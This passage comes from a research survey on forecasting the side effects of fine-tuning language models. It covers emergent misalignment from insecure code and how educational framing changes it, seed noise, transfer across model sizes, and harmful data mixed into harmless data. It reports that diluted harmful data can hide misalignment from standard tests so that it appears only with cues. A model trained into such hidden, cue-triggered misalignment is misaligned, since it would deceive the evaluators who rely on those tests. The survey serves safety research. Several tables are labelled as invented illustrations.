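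Depending on the target, 9% to 54% of the compounds belonged to at least one cliff. Methods of every kind tended to make larger errors on these compounds. In the worst case, the typical error was 0.52 logarithmic units higher on cliff compounds than on all test compounds, or a further factor of 3.3 in predicted potency. For the method with the best average result, the gap averaged 0.08 units (a factor of 1.2) but reached 0.32 (a factor of 2.1) on one target. The gap between cliff compounds and ordinary ones is larger than these figures, because the error on all test compounds includes the cliff compounds.

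Neural networks that learned directly from molecular structure did worse on cliffs than simpler methods that used descriptors designed by chemists. For most targets, a method with a low overall error also had a low error on cliffs. This link was strong above roughly 1,000 training compounds but less reliable when there were few. Luo and colleagues fitted TuneAhead to about 600 runs, which is below that figure, but nobody knows whether the figure applies to fine-tuning.

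Van Tilborg and colleagues split the data so that every test compound closely resembled some of the compounds used for fitting. The extra error on cliffs therefore did not come from extrapolation, and a check based on leverage or on distance to the nearest neighbours would have marked the predictions for these compounds as reliable.

Cliffs are easier to predict when one member of the pair has already been measured. *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* tested how well nine models could judge which matched pairs of compounds were cliffs, using a correlation score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Many of the models scored above 0.5 when the activity of one compound was known, but only about 0.3 when neither was. The drop came mainly from missed cliffs rather than false alarms.

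### The same code, requested for teaching

The best-known candidate for a cliff in fine-tuning comes from the original work on emergent misalignment. Betley's group made a second version of their insecure-code dataset by adding text, worded differently across prompts, in which the user asks for vulnerable code for an educational purpose, such as a security class. The answers still contain vulnerable code. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the first version, but the group found no such effect with the second.

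*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) shows that models trained on the educational version write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. Both learn the narrow skill equally well, so the second model did not simply learn less from its data. The models differ in what else they learn.

The difference is smaller than it first appeared. With the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", the educational models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the base model gave none. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1 with three training runs. Of the answers to ordinary questions, 0.6% were misaligned, rising to 7.3% when the question contained an educational cue. That is still far below the roughly 50% that another study found in GPT-4.1 trained on the original insecure code. The size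 of a cliff therefore depends on the test prompts as well as on the two datasets.

Computing the index for the GPT-4o pair requires a similarity, but nobody has published one, so the similarities in the table below are invented. The rates for insecure code come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which reports that the original study measured 20% on eight questions selected after the fact, but only 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. The educational version counts as 0%.

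| Test questions | Difference in rate, in points | Similarity (invented) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight selected | 20 | 0.95 | 400 |
| 48 registered in advance | 6 | 0.95 | 120 |
| Eight selected | 20 | 0.80 | 100 |

For comparison, two unrelated datasets with a similarity of 0.5 and a 10-point difference would have an index of 20. The pair in the table looks steep in every row, but changing either the questions or the similarity measure can change its index by a factor of more than three. The index can therefore be used to rank pairs measured the same way within one collection of runs, but a single value means little.

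Activity cliffs are most dangerous for a developer when a small change to the dataset sharply increases unwanted behaviour. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on vulnerable code for a security course and finds no side effects, then removes the explanations from the prompts to make the dataset tidier. A predictor that copies the result of the most similar past run would forecast a 0% rate of unwanted behaviour, and a domain check would find the two datasets very similar, even though the true rate could be 20%.

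### A difference in length

Another case shows how easily researchers can mistake the cause of a change. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a misaligned model can recover. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky answers to 6,000 questions about money, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. At intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a judge model scored the answers.

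Misalignment rose quickly in the first phase. In the second, about 40 safe examples were enough to reduce it sharply. The model then stayed aligned when it was trained on the risky answers again, so the safe examples also seemed to protect it from becoming misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They made a new version with each safe answer about as long as its risky counterpart, and repeated the cycle. The protection disappeared, and the risky answers could misalign the model again. Rao and colleagues concluded that the difference in length explains most of the apparent rapid recovery.

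The two versions of the safe dataset give the same kind of advice, so a descriptor of the advice's topic or quality would place them close together, but a descriptor of response length would easily separate them. This is a mild case, because average response length is among the first things anyone would record about a dataset. It is also less well established than the teaching case, because Rao and colleagues report the misalignment rates only as curves and do not mention repeating the runs.

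### Telling a cliff from noise

Two runs on the same dataset can also give different results. Each run uses a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. If a developer fine-tunes once on each of two similar datasets and the resulting models show a behaviour at different rates, the difference may come from the seeds alone.

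A yes-or-no verdict makes this worse. Only 66% of the datasets that Ye and colleagues retrained on passed their rule again. If every dataset had a 66% chance of passing, two identical copies would get opposite verdicts 45% of the time (2 × 0.66 × 0.34). The true share is lower because some datasets pass almost every time and others rarely do, but many apparent cliffs between yes and no would still be noise.

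Each dataset entered the collection by scoring above a threshold in one run, and some failed to reproduce because they had passed by luck. A looser rule, which compares the model only with its own starting rate, would still have rejected 25% of the datasets on retraining. The datasets that failed the stricter rule had a median original score of 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.103 for those that passed. Both groups had weak effects, so a low score is a poor guide to which datasets will reproduce.

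Repeating the runs on both datasets separates the two explanations. The next table contains invented rates, in percent, and each list gives the results from five seeds.

| Pair | First dataset | Second dataset | Gap in the first runs | Average gap | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18, 22, 20, 25, 15 | 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 | 17 | 19 | 1.7 |
| Q | 31, 4, 12, 2, 26 | 3, 22, 9, 17, 4 | 28 | 4 | 6.9 |

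A developer who had done only the first run on each dataset would have called Q the steeper cliff. With a similarity of 0.95 for both pairs, its index would be 560, compared with 340 for P. After five seeds, the average gap for P is 11 times its standard error, while the gap for Q is smaller than its standard error. The standard error here is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two lists and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of seeds. Both datasets need repeats, because a single run on the second one could itself be an unlucky draw. Sampling more answers from one fine-tuned model is not a substitute, since it measures that model more precisely without showing what another seed would have produced.

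A simpler check is whether every run on one dataset scores higher than every run on the other. If the datasets were really equivalent, this would happen by chance 33% of the time with two seeds each, 10% with three, 3% with four and 0.8% with five. The check therefore needs at least four seeds on each to give convincing evidence that the datasets differ.

Schreiber and Goldstein show that two seeds can be too few to establish whether similar datasets teach different behaviour. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on a matching set of secure code, and a judge scored the models' answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The gap in scores between the insecure-code and secure-code versions was statistically significant on both seeds for two models, and on only one seed for three others.

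| Base model | Gap with the first seed | Gap with the second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein count only the first two models as consistently affected, yet the average gap for Llama-3.1-70B is 1.5 points, larger than the 1.1 for Qwen3-235B. Judging by the differences between seeds across the five models, the gap for a single seed typically varies by about 0.7 points, and the average of two seeds by about 0.5. It would therefore be hard to tell which of the two models has the larger effect. This estimate of the variation is rough because it assumes that all five models vary equally and includes only models in which at least one seed reached significance.

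Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. On some individual questions, the misalignment rate rose abruptly past a certain share of insecure code, or rose and then fell as that share increased. They trained six models with different seeds at three of the shares, and the 95% intervals of the highest and lowest rates did not overlap. These changes are therefore real, but the mixtures differ too much from one another to count as matched pairs.

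Chemists often lack repeated measurements, so Guha and Medina-Franco (2014), in *On the validity versus utility of activity landscapes*, proposed shuffling the activities and the similarities many times, recomputing the index for each pair, and keeping only the cliffs steeper than the shuffled data would usually produce. They add that repeated measurements would be a more direct test. A fine-tuning developer can get these by repeating the same run.

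### A jump in learning, or a missing descriptor?

A cliff that repeats have confirmed has two possible explanations. The model may learn in jumps, so that a tiny change in the data switches it from one behaviour to another. Or the two datasets may look alike only because the descriptors leave out the feature that explains the difference in behaviour.

If training selects a character for the assistant, small changes to a dataset might change its behaviour abruptly. When a dataset fits a malicious programmer and a helpful teacher about equally well, a few changed words could decide which one the assistant comes to resemble. Dubiński and colleagues found abrupt changes on single questions, which is consistent with this idea.

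Other evidence for jumps is weaker. An earlier study had reported that the direction of the LoRA weights turned sharply when a model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn near step 200 of their first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases. Their scoring can also make a gradual change look sudden. They counted an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100, so a model whose answers slid gradually from 40 to 20 would appear to jump as they crossed that threshold.

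A person reading the teaching pair would notice a difference that suggests a missing descriptor. The two datasets share most of their words, but in one the assistant slips security holes into an unaware user's work, and in the other it does what the user asked. A descriptor for the apparent intent behind each answer would place the two far apart, much as a descriptor for branching separates neopentane from pentane. The choice of descriptor can strongly affect the landscape. For one set of 48 compounds, Guha and Medina-Franco found that one way of describing the structures gave a landscape clearly different from shuffled data, while another gave one that chance could easily have produced (p = 0.31).

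Apparent intent can be too easy an explanation, because any two datasets differ in some way and one can always name a feature that separates them after seeing the results. A descriptor is useful for forecasting only if someone can compute it before training and it works on new pairs. Apparent intent does not yet meet that standard. It also doesn't explain why the educational models still gave some misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned teaching, even though their training data contained no deception of the user.

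A missing descriptor is still the better explanation for the teaching pair, because the added text has an obvious meaning and changes the outcome in the direction that meaning suggests. The response-length case also supports a missing descriptor, though a much simpler one. Neither case rules out a real jump, because neither shows that the outcome would change smoothly with intent or length. Adding the missing descriptor would let a predictor forecast such pairs correctly, but no descriptor would help much if tiny changes in intent changed the model's behaviour unpredictably.

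### A matched-pair test

A researcher could decide between the explanations for the teaching pair by keeping the answers fixed and changing only one sentence in each prompt. Nobody has carried out the design below in this form.

| Sentence added to each prompt | Outcome if intent is what matters | Outcome if small changes tip the model unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| None | High rate | High rate |
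| Asks for vulnerable code for a class | Low rate | Low rate |
| Makes the same request in other words | Low rate | Either |
| Mentions a deadline, at the same length | High rate | Either |
| Asks for vulnerable code to plant in a rival's product | High rate | Either |

The first two rows repeat the known result and cannot distinguish between the explanations. The deadline sentence controls for length, which misled Rao and colleagues at first. The request to harm a rival separates intent from permission. In that version the user also asks for vulnerable code, so a low rate would mean that the request matters regardless of its purpose. With five seeds for each version, the test takes 25 runs. The researcher should use both ordinary questions and questions with a teaching cue, since a model can look harmless when tested only on ordinary ones.

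Another series of datasets could state the purpose less and less clearly, from an explicit mention of a class to a vague remark about studying. Before any training, readers would score each version for how clearly the user wants vulnerable code. If the misalignment rate falls steadily as the score rises, the original cliff appeared because the descriptors did not capture this property. If the rate drops from high to low between two neighbouring versions with every seed, what the model learns does change abruptly in response to a small change in the data.

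The researcher then has to test the same score on other material, such as wrong medical advice, which an assistant can give to a patient or write on request as the incorrect options for an exam. The readers would score both versions by the rules they used for code, and the researcher would publish the forecast before starting the fine-tuning runs. If the score failed to predict which version causes misalignment, apparent intent would explain the code datasets but would not work as a general descriptor.

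## Predicting across model sizes and families

Researchers who look for activity cliffs usually compare runs that share a base model. Changing the base model is a larger step, and a tempting one, because small models are cheap to experiment on. A developer might afford hundreds of runs on a model with 1 billion weights but only one on the model meant for release. To use the small runs, the developer has to rely on at least one of three claims:

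- The dataset has the same effect on the larger model.
- The prediction method still works there, once someone refits it to runs on that model.
- A predictor fitted to runs on small models works there unchanged.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. Suppose a dataset raises the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 6% on a small model and from 1% to 50% on a large one. The dataset has a side effect on both models, and a predictor refitted to large-model runs might forecast the 50% accurately, but one fitted only to small models could still forecast 6% for the large model.

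### Whether a dataset keeps its effect

Ye and colleagues ran the largest test of this. They found their 6,575 datasets by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, then used the same LoRA recipe to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B on each dataset. They counted a dataset as keeping its effect on a model if fine-tuning raised the behaviour significantly above that model's starting rate.

| Datasets | Tested on | Share that kept their effect |
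|---|---|---|
| All | Qwen3-14B | 82% |
| All | All five models | 72% |
| Those that induce a nineteenth-century persona | All five models | 85% |
| Those that induce support for drunk driving | All five models | 55% |
| Those whose effect the auditors predicted | All five models | 84% |
| Those whose effect all three auditors missed | All five models | 53% |

The auditors are language models that read a dataset and pick its side effect from a list of eight. Developers most need forecasts for datasets that look harmless to every reader, but those are the datasets for which a result from one small model least often holds on other models. Weak effects may explain part of this difference, since they often disappear even when the same model is retrained.

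More than 90% of the datasets kept their effect on the Llama models, so fewer lost their effect when the model family changed than when model size increased eightfold within the Qwen3 family. But the Llama models are close in size to the original model, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a large Llama.

The test is easy to pass, because it compares each model only with its own starting rate. Ordinary training data can also raise some behaviours above that rate, so some of the apparent transfer may come from fine-tuning in general. But some of the failures on larger models must be noise, because when Ye and colleagues retrained the original model on a later sample of datasets, a quarter of them failed the same kind of test.

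Ye and colleagues conclude that side effects are largely properties of the data rather than of one model. That is a fair conclusion about whether an effect appears at all. Subliminal learning from number lists is an exception, since it needs a teacher and student with the same base model. But hundreds of the datasets in the collection consist of answers that GPT-4.1 wrote while instructed to hold a trait. Even with every visible hint filtered out, these datasets still passed the trait to a Qwen model.

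### Effects that appear only in larger models

These datasets all affected a small model to begin with, so the transfer figures don't measure how often a small model shows no effect where a large one would. Insecure code is one case where a dataset can affect a large model but not a small one.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the gap in alignment scores between the insecure-code and secure-code versions of a model tended to grow with model size across 12 open models and GPT-4o (correlation 0.67). For GPT-4o, they used an outside estimate of 200 billion weights. The gap was 3.7 points out of 10 for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, and close to zero for the smallest models. The two open models that showed the effect with both seeds were the largest chat models, both above 200 billion weights.

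Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion weights, in which the larger models were somewhat less misaligned, though not significantly so. A developer who had tested only smaller models and extended that trend would have wrongly predicted less misalignment at 671 billion weights.

The evidence for a sharp threshold at 200 billion parameters is weaker, since Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average gap than Qwen3-235B. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 without post-training has as many parameters as the chat version, but its gap is about half as large, at 1.8 points. Schreiber and Goldstein also set the learning rate separately for each model, so the models differed in more than size. Size explains 45% of the variation in their results, which is too little to forecast the result for a particular model.

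The size at which an effect appears also depends on the dataset. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and the effect again grew with size (correlation 0.90). Another group they cite found that after fine-tuning on medical data, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B 0 to 9% of the time, while insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B. A developer who fine-tunes a small model on medical advice could therefore detect the problem but would underestimate it, and might detect nothing after fine-tuning the same model on insecure code.

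A similar problem affected the forecaster trained to predict its own fine-tuning, which worked with 4 billion weights but not with 0.5 billion. The small forecaster failed partly because its predictions were too high or too low overall. Scoring by correlation removes that kind of error, but the small forecaster still did worse than the baseline that ignored the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning hardly changed the small model's answers, so the result is weak evidence about the method and better evidence that side effects can be absent at that size.

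The same researchers could not reproduce surprising side effects, including nine published cases, in models of up to 14 billion weights. They suspect that size explains this too, because the original experiments used much larger models.

This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found thousands of surprising datasets using a model of 1.7 billion weights. The results probably differ because the other group started with datasets that worked on large models and tried them on small ones, while Ye and colleagues kept whatever worked on a small model. Small models can therefore have surprising side effects, but often from different datasets than large models do. To measure how many of a large model's side effects don't appear in small models, researchers would have to search for datasets on a large model and then fine-tune small models on them.

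### Refitting a method on another model

TuneAhead forecasts an exam score from facts about the data and a short probe run. It provides the best evidence that a method can work on several models. Luo and colleagues collected new runs on two other base models and fitted a new predictor for each model. The table also shows ProxyLM, which uses the scores of small stand-in models.

| Base model | Runs collected | TuneAhead's typical error, in points | Forecasts within 3 points | ProxyLM's typical error, in points |
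|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About 1,320 | 1.47 | 95.1% | 2.11 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 400 | 5.02 | 73.3% | 6.76 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 450 | 3.75 | 74.6% | 4.00 |

TuneAhead still did better than the alternatives on both new models, but its lead over ProxyLM shrank from 30% on the main model to 6% on Qwen2-0.5B. An error of 5 points also makes TuneAhead much less useful for choosing between two reasonable datasets.

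Luo and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the smaller collections of runs. That is plausible, and they could check it without new training by refitting the main predictor to a random 400 of its runs. If its error rose to about 5 points, the number of runs would explain the result on Llama. If it stayed near 2, Llama's outcomes would be harder to predict for some other reason.

They describe the results as "evidence of framework portability rather than evidence of universal zero-shot transfer". Zero-shot transfer would mean using the predictor on a new model without fitting it to any of that model's runs. They expect that developers may need to collect some new runs first if the base model is substantially different.

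Collecting 400 scores for a model of similar size takes about 3,600 GPU-hours, at three GPU-hours per run and three runs per score. A developer who changes base models every few months would have to repeat this each time, unless a few dozen runs turn out to be enough. Luo and colleagues leave that question for future work.

There are two good reasons not to use the old predictor unchanged. First, some of its descriptors, such as the size of the gradients and the distance the weights move, depend on how many weights are being trained. Its trees split runs at fixed values of these descriptors, so on a much larger model every run might fall on the same side of a split. Second, none of the 24 descriptors records the base model's own exam score. When all the runs shared one base model, that score was constant and could not help the trees distinguish between runs. On a weaker model, leaving it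 out could make the predictions wrong by roughly the same amount for every dataset.

### Using a fitted predictor unchanged

No one appears to have published a test of whether a predictor fitted to side-effect rates in small models can forecast those rates in a much larger one. Chen and colleagues' benchmark comes closest, because its test cases use models that were not used to fit their formula. But the formula forecasts only whether misbehaviour will increase, not by how much, and its score combines results from all the test models, so it does not isolate the effect of size.

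The evidence is better for predicting ordinary performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the training histories of open models to forecast their accuracy on 66 tasks. The network also worked on model families and sizes it had not been trained on. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. However, its inputs include the target model's accuracy so far and current losses, so it can make a forecast only after that model's training has begun. It also predicts progress in general training, not the side effects of fine-tuning.

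The standard curves are called scaling laws. They describe how performance changes with the number of weights, the amount of data or the amount of compute. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) fits one to fine-tuning results for three model families, Qwen, OPT and Llama:

error = κC^(−β) + E∞

Here C is compute, κ sets the overall level, β sets how fast the error falls, and E∞ is the error that no amount of compute would remove. With β = 0.1, each doubling of compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 7%. The curve is smooth and always falls, which suits accuracy on a task the model is being trained to do. It cannot describe a side effect that is absent in small models and appears in large ones.

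Researchers disagree about how reliable such curves are even for accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple power law fits 12 benchmarks across 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion weights. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that small changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend. These findings are compatible if the curves hold mainly when everything except scale stays the same. The power law was fitted to experiments that kept the ratio of training text to weights fixed, and other ratios required an extended version. Models from different families differ in much more than that ratio.

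### Small models as stand-ins

A developer who only needs to choose between datasets does not need to forecast the rate, as long as small and large models rank the datasets in the same order. Researchers have carefully tested whether they do in pre-training, where small models commonly stand in for large ones.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten selections of text. The losses of models with 57 million weights generally correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. As stand-ins for larger models, models with 40 million weights did well on four of six test sets but worse on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering sets. A stand-in that works for one outcome may therefore fail for another on the same data.

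Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often such rankings lead to the right choice. They trained models on 25 collections of text and compared all 300 pairs of collections. The ranking at 150 million weights picked the better collection at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs and the wrong one in about 60 pairs. None of the eight ways they tried of fitting scaling laws to several sizes gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size.

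The ranking can also depend on the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million weights on two versions of the same web text, one with more duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version came out ahead. Their explanation starts from the effect of a single training step on the test loss:

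change in loss ≈ −ηa + (η²/2)b

η is the learning rate, a measures how well the gradient on the training data agrees with the gradient on the test data, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. Suppose one dataset has a = 3 and b = 40, and another has a = 2 and b = 10. At η = 0.01 the loss falls by 0.028 with the first and 0.020 with the second, so the first is better. At η = 0.1 it falls by 0.10 and 0.15, and the order is reversed.

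As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the stand-ins at a very low learning rate, where b hardly matters. With a rate at least 30 times lower than usual, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a 1-billion-weight model whose settings they had tuned for each dataset.

This remedy could hide side effects. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, the model still learned the coding task almost fully, but 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared. A stand-in trained at a very low rate might therefore rank datasets well by their effect on performance without showing the side effect the developer wanted to find. Nobody has tested this directly.

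### Fitting a trend to three sizes

A developer who has fine-tuned several small models can fit a line to the results and extend it to larger models. In the following invented example, the developer fine-tunes models with 1, 4 and 16 billion weights on one dataset and wants to predict the result for one with 64 billion. A judge scores each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and answers that score below 30 count as misaligned. To fit the line, the developer counts each fourfold increase in size as one step.

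| Case | Measure | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion | Forecast for 64 billion | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Misaligned answers, % | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Hidden growth | Misaligned answers, % | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 31 |
| Hidden growth | Average score | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Real threshold | Misaligned answers, % | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Real threshold | Average score | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 35 |

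When growth is hidden, answers get steadily worse as model size increases, but few fall below the cutoff until the last step. For example, if the cutoff is 30 and scores have a standard deviation of 10, about 2% of answers fall below it when the average is 50, and 31% do when the average is 35. A line fitted to the average scores predicts this jump exactly, but a line fitted to the percentages misses it. If the behaviour has a real threshold, neither measure can predict the change.

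A leverage check would flag all five forecasts, because a point one step beyond three evenly spaced sizes has a leverage of 2.33, above the cutoff of 2. Even if the straight line is correct, the typical error is 1.8 times the noise in a single run, so noise of 3 points becomes an error of 5.5 points. But the check cannot distinguish steady growth from a threshold, because it uses only the sizes and not the outcomes.

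Pre-training studies suggest that models improve in ways accuracy doesn't show often enough to make a continuous measure worthwhile. On some benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues' rankings from small models were uninformative until compute passed a certain level, then improved steadily. When they replaced accuracy with the model's probability of the correct answer, they could predict more than 80% of choices on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the compute. Khaddaj and colleagues found that even small proxy models that scored no better than guessing could have losses that correlated highly with the large model's.

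For side effects, the counterpart would be the probability of a misaligned answer, measured on fixed examples. Such a measure may mislead, though. Ye and colleagues trained a model to write datasets that made answers showing a behaviour more probable than neutral ones. This measure kept improving for all eight behaviours, but the rate at which fine-tuned models showed the behaviour peaked and then fell. For a preference for academia, the rate fell from 0.163 to 0.077. Optimising a measure this hard usually makes it less reliable, so it may work better when researchers only use it to compare models.

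Ye and colleagues' runs would also allow a first direct test of whether a predictor works unchanged on a larger model. A researcher could fit a predictor to the measured rates on the five models with up to 8 billion weights, leaving out some datasets, and then forecast the rates for those datasets on Qwen3-14B. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than copying each dataset's rate from Qwen3-8B. Success would support forecasts across a small increase in size, but 14 billion weights is far below the size at which fine-tuning on insecure code reliably misaligned Schreiber and Goldstein's open models.

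## Predicting the effect of a new data mixture

Even on a familiar base model, a developer rarely fine-tunes on a single dataset. A run may combine customer-support dialogues, code and safety examples that the developer may have tested only separately. Most forecasts for such a run assume additivity, meaning that the effect of the mixture is the sum of the separate effects, each multiplied by the dataset's share s of the examples.

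effect(mixture) = s_A × effect(A) + s_B × effect(B) + …

Some methods in the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) rely on this assumption explicitly. They train a few expert models and use a linear combination of them as a stand-in for a model trained on the mixture. MDF and the projection difference have a similar assumption built in, because both average over examples, and a mixture's average is always the average of its parts, weighted by their shares.

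### When two harmless datasets do harm together

The interaction term measures how far additivity fails:

interaction = effect(A + B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Measuring how datasets A and B interact takes four training runs, one with neither dataset, one with A alone, one with B alone, and one with both. In this invented example, A contains 3,000 sales dialogues in which the assistant presses customers to buy, and B contains 3,000 answers without any warnings or disclaimers. Ordinary data makes up the rest of each run, so every run has 6,000 examples.

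| Training data | Misaligned answers, % | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 1 | – |
| A and ordinary data | 2 | 1 |
| B and ordinary data | 3 | 2 |
| A and B | 19 | 18 |

The interaction is 18 − 1 − 2 = 15 points. Adding the separate effects gives a forecast of 4%, which a developer might accept, but the true rate is 19%.

Because the interaction combines four measured rates, it is noisier than any of them. If the rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, an interaction calculated from four single runs has a standard error of 6 points, and averaging five seeds per mixture reduces that to 2.7. Testing every pair among ten datasets takes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 runs before any repeats, and still misses effects that appear only when three datasets are combined.

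A cutoff for misaligned answers can also create an interaction in the rates, just as it hid the growth across model sizes. Suppose the average alignment score is 65 after ordinary data, 50 after A, 50 after B and 35 after both. The drops in score add exactly, but with the cutoff and spread from the model-size example, the rates of misaligned answers are about 0%, 2%, 2% and 31%, an interaction of about 27 points. Testing additivity on the scores as well as the rates is therefore worthwhile.

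The best measurements of interactions come from pre-training and concern ability rather than side effects. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open models whose training data could be divided into eight domains, such as code, books and mathematics. Combining code with mathematics or science was associated with more improvement than the sum of their separate effects, while combining mathematics with books was associated with less. Yet including these pairwise terms raised the median R² on held-out models only from 0.906 to 0.912, so predictions that ignored interactions were almost as accurate. The models came from different groups and differed in more than their data. The paper leaves open whether the same pairs interact in fine-tuning.

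### What an average hides

If a share s of the examples is harmful, the average hidden state that MDF adds to the model is

h = s × h_harmful + (1 − s) × h_rest

With s = 5%, only a twentieth of the harmful part remains. Raising the multiplier α cannot restore it, because that also enlarges the rest, and Qwen3-14B already produced nonsense at α = 3.

Parts of a mixture can also cancel out. Suppose 10% of a dataset's responses lie 18 units further along the flattery vector than the model's own answers, and the other 90% lie 2 units in the opposite direction. The projection difference is 0.1 × 18 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, the same as for a dataset of the model's own responses. Fine-tuning could still teach the model to flatter people on prompts like those in the 10% and to be blunt everywhere else.

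Nobody has tested MDF on such a mixture. *From Data to Behavior* notes that its training sets consisted entirely of biased examples, says mixtures are likely to be harder, and leaves them to future work. The use of all-biased training sets also limits its finding that four examples are enough to forecast the direction of the Reagan effect. If only 5% of the examples were biased, four chosen at random would include no biased example 81% of the time, and even 32 would include none 19% of the time.

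Sorting the examples into groups and averaging each group separately can reduce dilution, but only if the harmful examples end up together. Dilution is less of a problem for a language model that reads the data, because it can detect the problem from a single poisonous recipe if the sample includes it.

### Diluting harmful data

Two groups have fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of harmful data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied how many answers were wrong. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat, and poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other dishes. They also asked their test questions with cues resembling the harmful data. For the code mixtures, the cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string.

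| Harmful data | Mixed with | Misalignment on ordinary questions | Misalignment with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (Wang) | Secure code | Mild at a 75% share | Not measured |
| Subtly wrong health advice (Wang) | Correct health advice | Appears at a 25% share | Not measured |
| Insecure code, GPT-4o (Dubiński) | Harmless chat | Below 0.4% at every share up to 90% | 22.3% at a 20% share, 25.0% at 90% |
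| Insecure code, GPT-4.1 (Dubiński) | Harmless chat | Below 2.1% at every share up to 90% | 31.2% at a 20% share, 43.3% at 90% |
| Poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o (Dubiński) | Harmless recipes | 0% at shares of 10–30% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three questions at a 20% share |

Additivity predicts rates here that are too high for ordinary questions and too low for questions with the coding cue. Other studies found misalignment rates of roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code alone. If effects were additive, a mixture with 90% insecure code would produce rates of 18% and 45%, but the measured rates on ordinary questions were far lower. With the coding cue, GPT-4o's rate was 25.0% at a 90% share, so additivity would predict about 5.6% at a 20% share, but the measured rate was four times that.

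Dilution therefore hid most of the harm from the standard test without removing it. Models trained with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when given the coding cue. The fish-recipe model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, so that test would have missed the problem too. Dilution still helped somewhat, because the average rate of misaligned answers with a cue fell along with the harmful share, and many users would never supply the cue. But a forecast of 0% that is correct for a general chatbot could be badly wrong for a coding assistant built on the same model.

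The type of harmless data may also matter. A mixture of 75% insecure code and 25% secure code caused mild misalignment on ordinary questions, but a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% chat caused almost none. A model can easily learn separate behaviours for chat and code because they look so different, whereas secure and insecure code answer the same kind of request. This explanation is tentative because the two groups used different questions and judges.

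The shares in the OpenAI experiment are not safe limits. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier data-poisoning research changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of harmful examples, because the dataset size was fixed. A 25% share meant 1,500 wrong answers, which would be only 0.25% of a dataset of 600,000.

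They did find an earlier warning sign inside the model. One feature of their sparse autoencoder, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity rose substantially when 5% of the data was harmful, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Measuring this requires a fine-tuned model, so it is not a forecast, but a developer could try it after a probe run.

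### Data-mixing laws

For pre-training, researchers have formulas that predict a model's loss from the proportions of its data. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed

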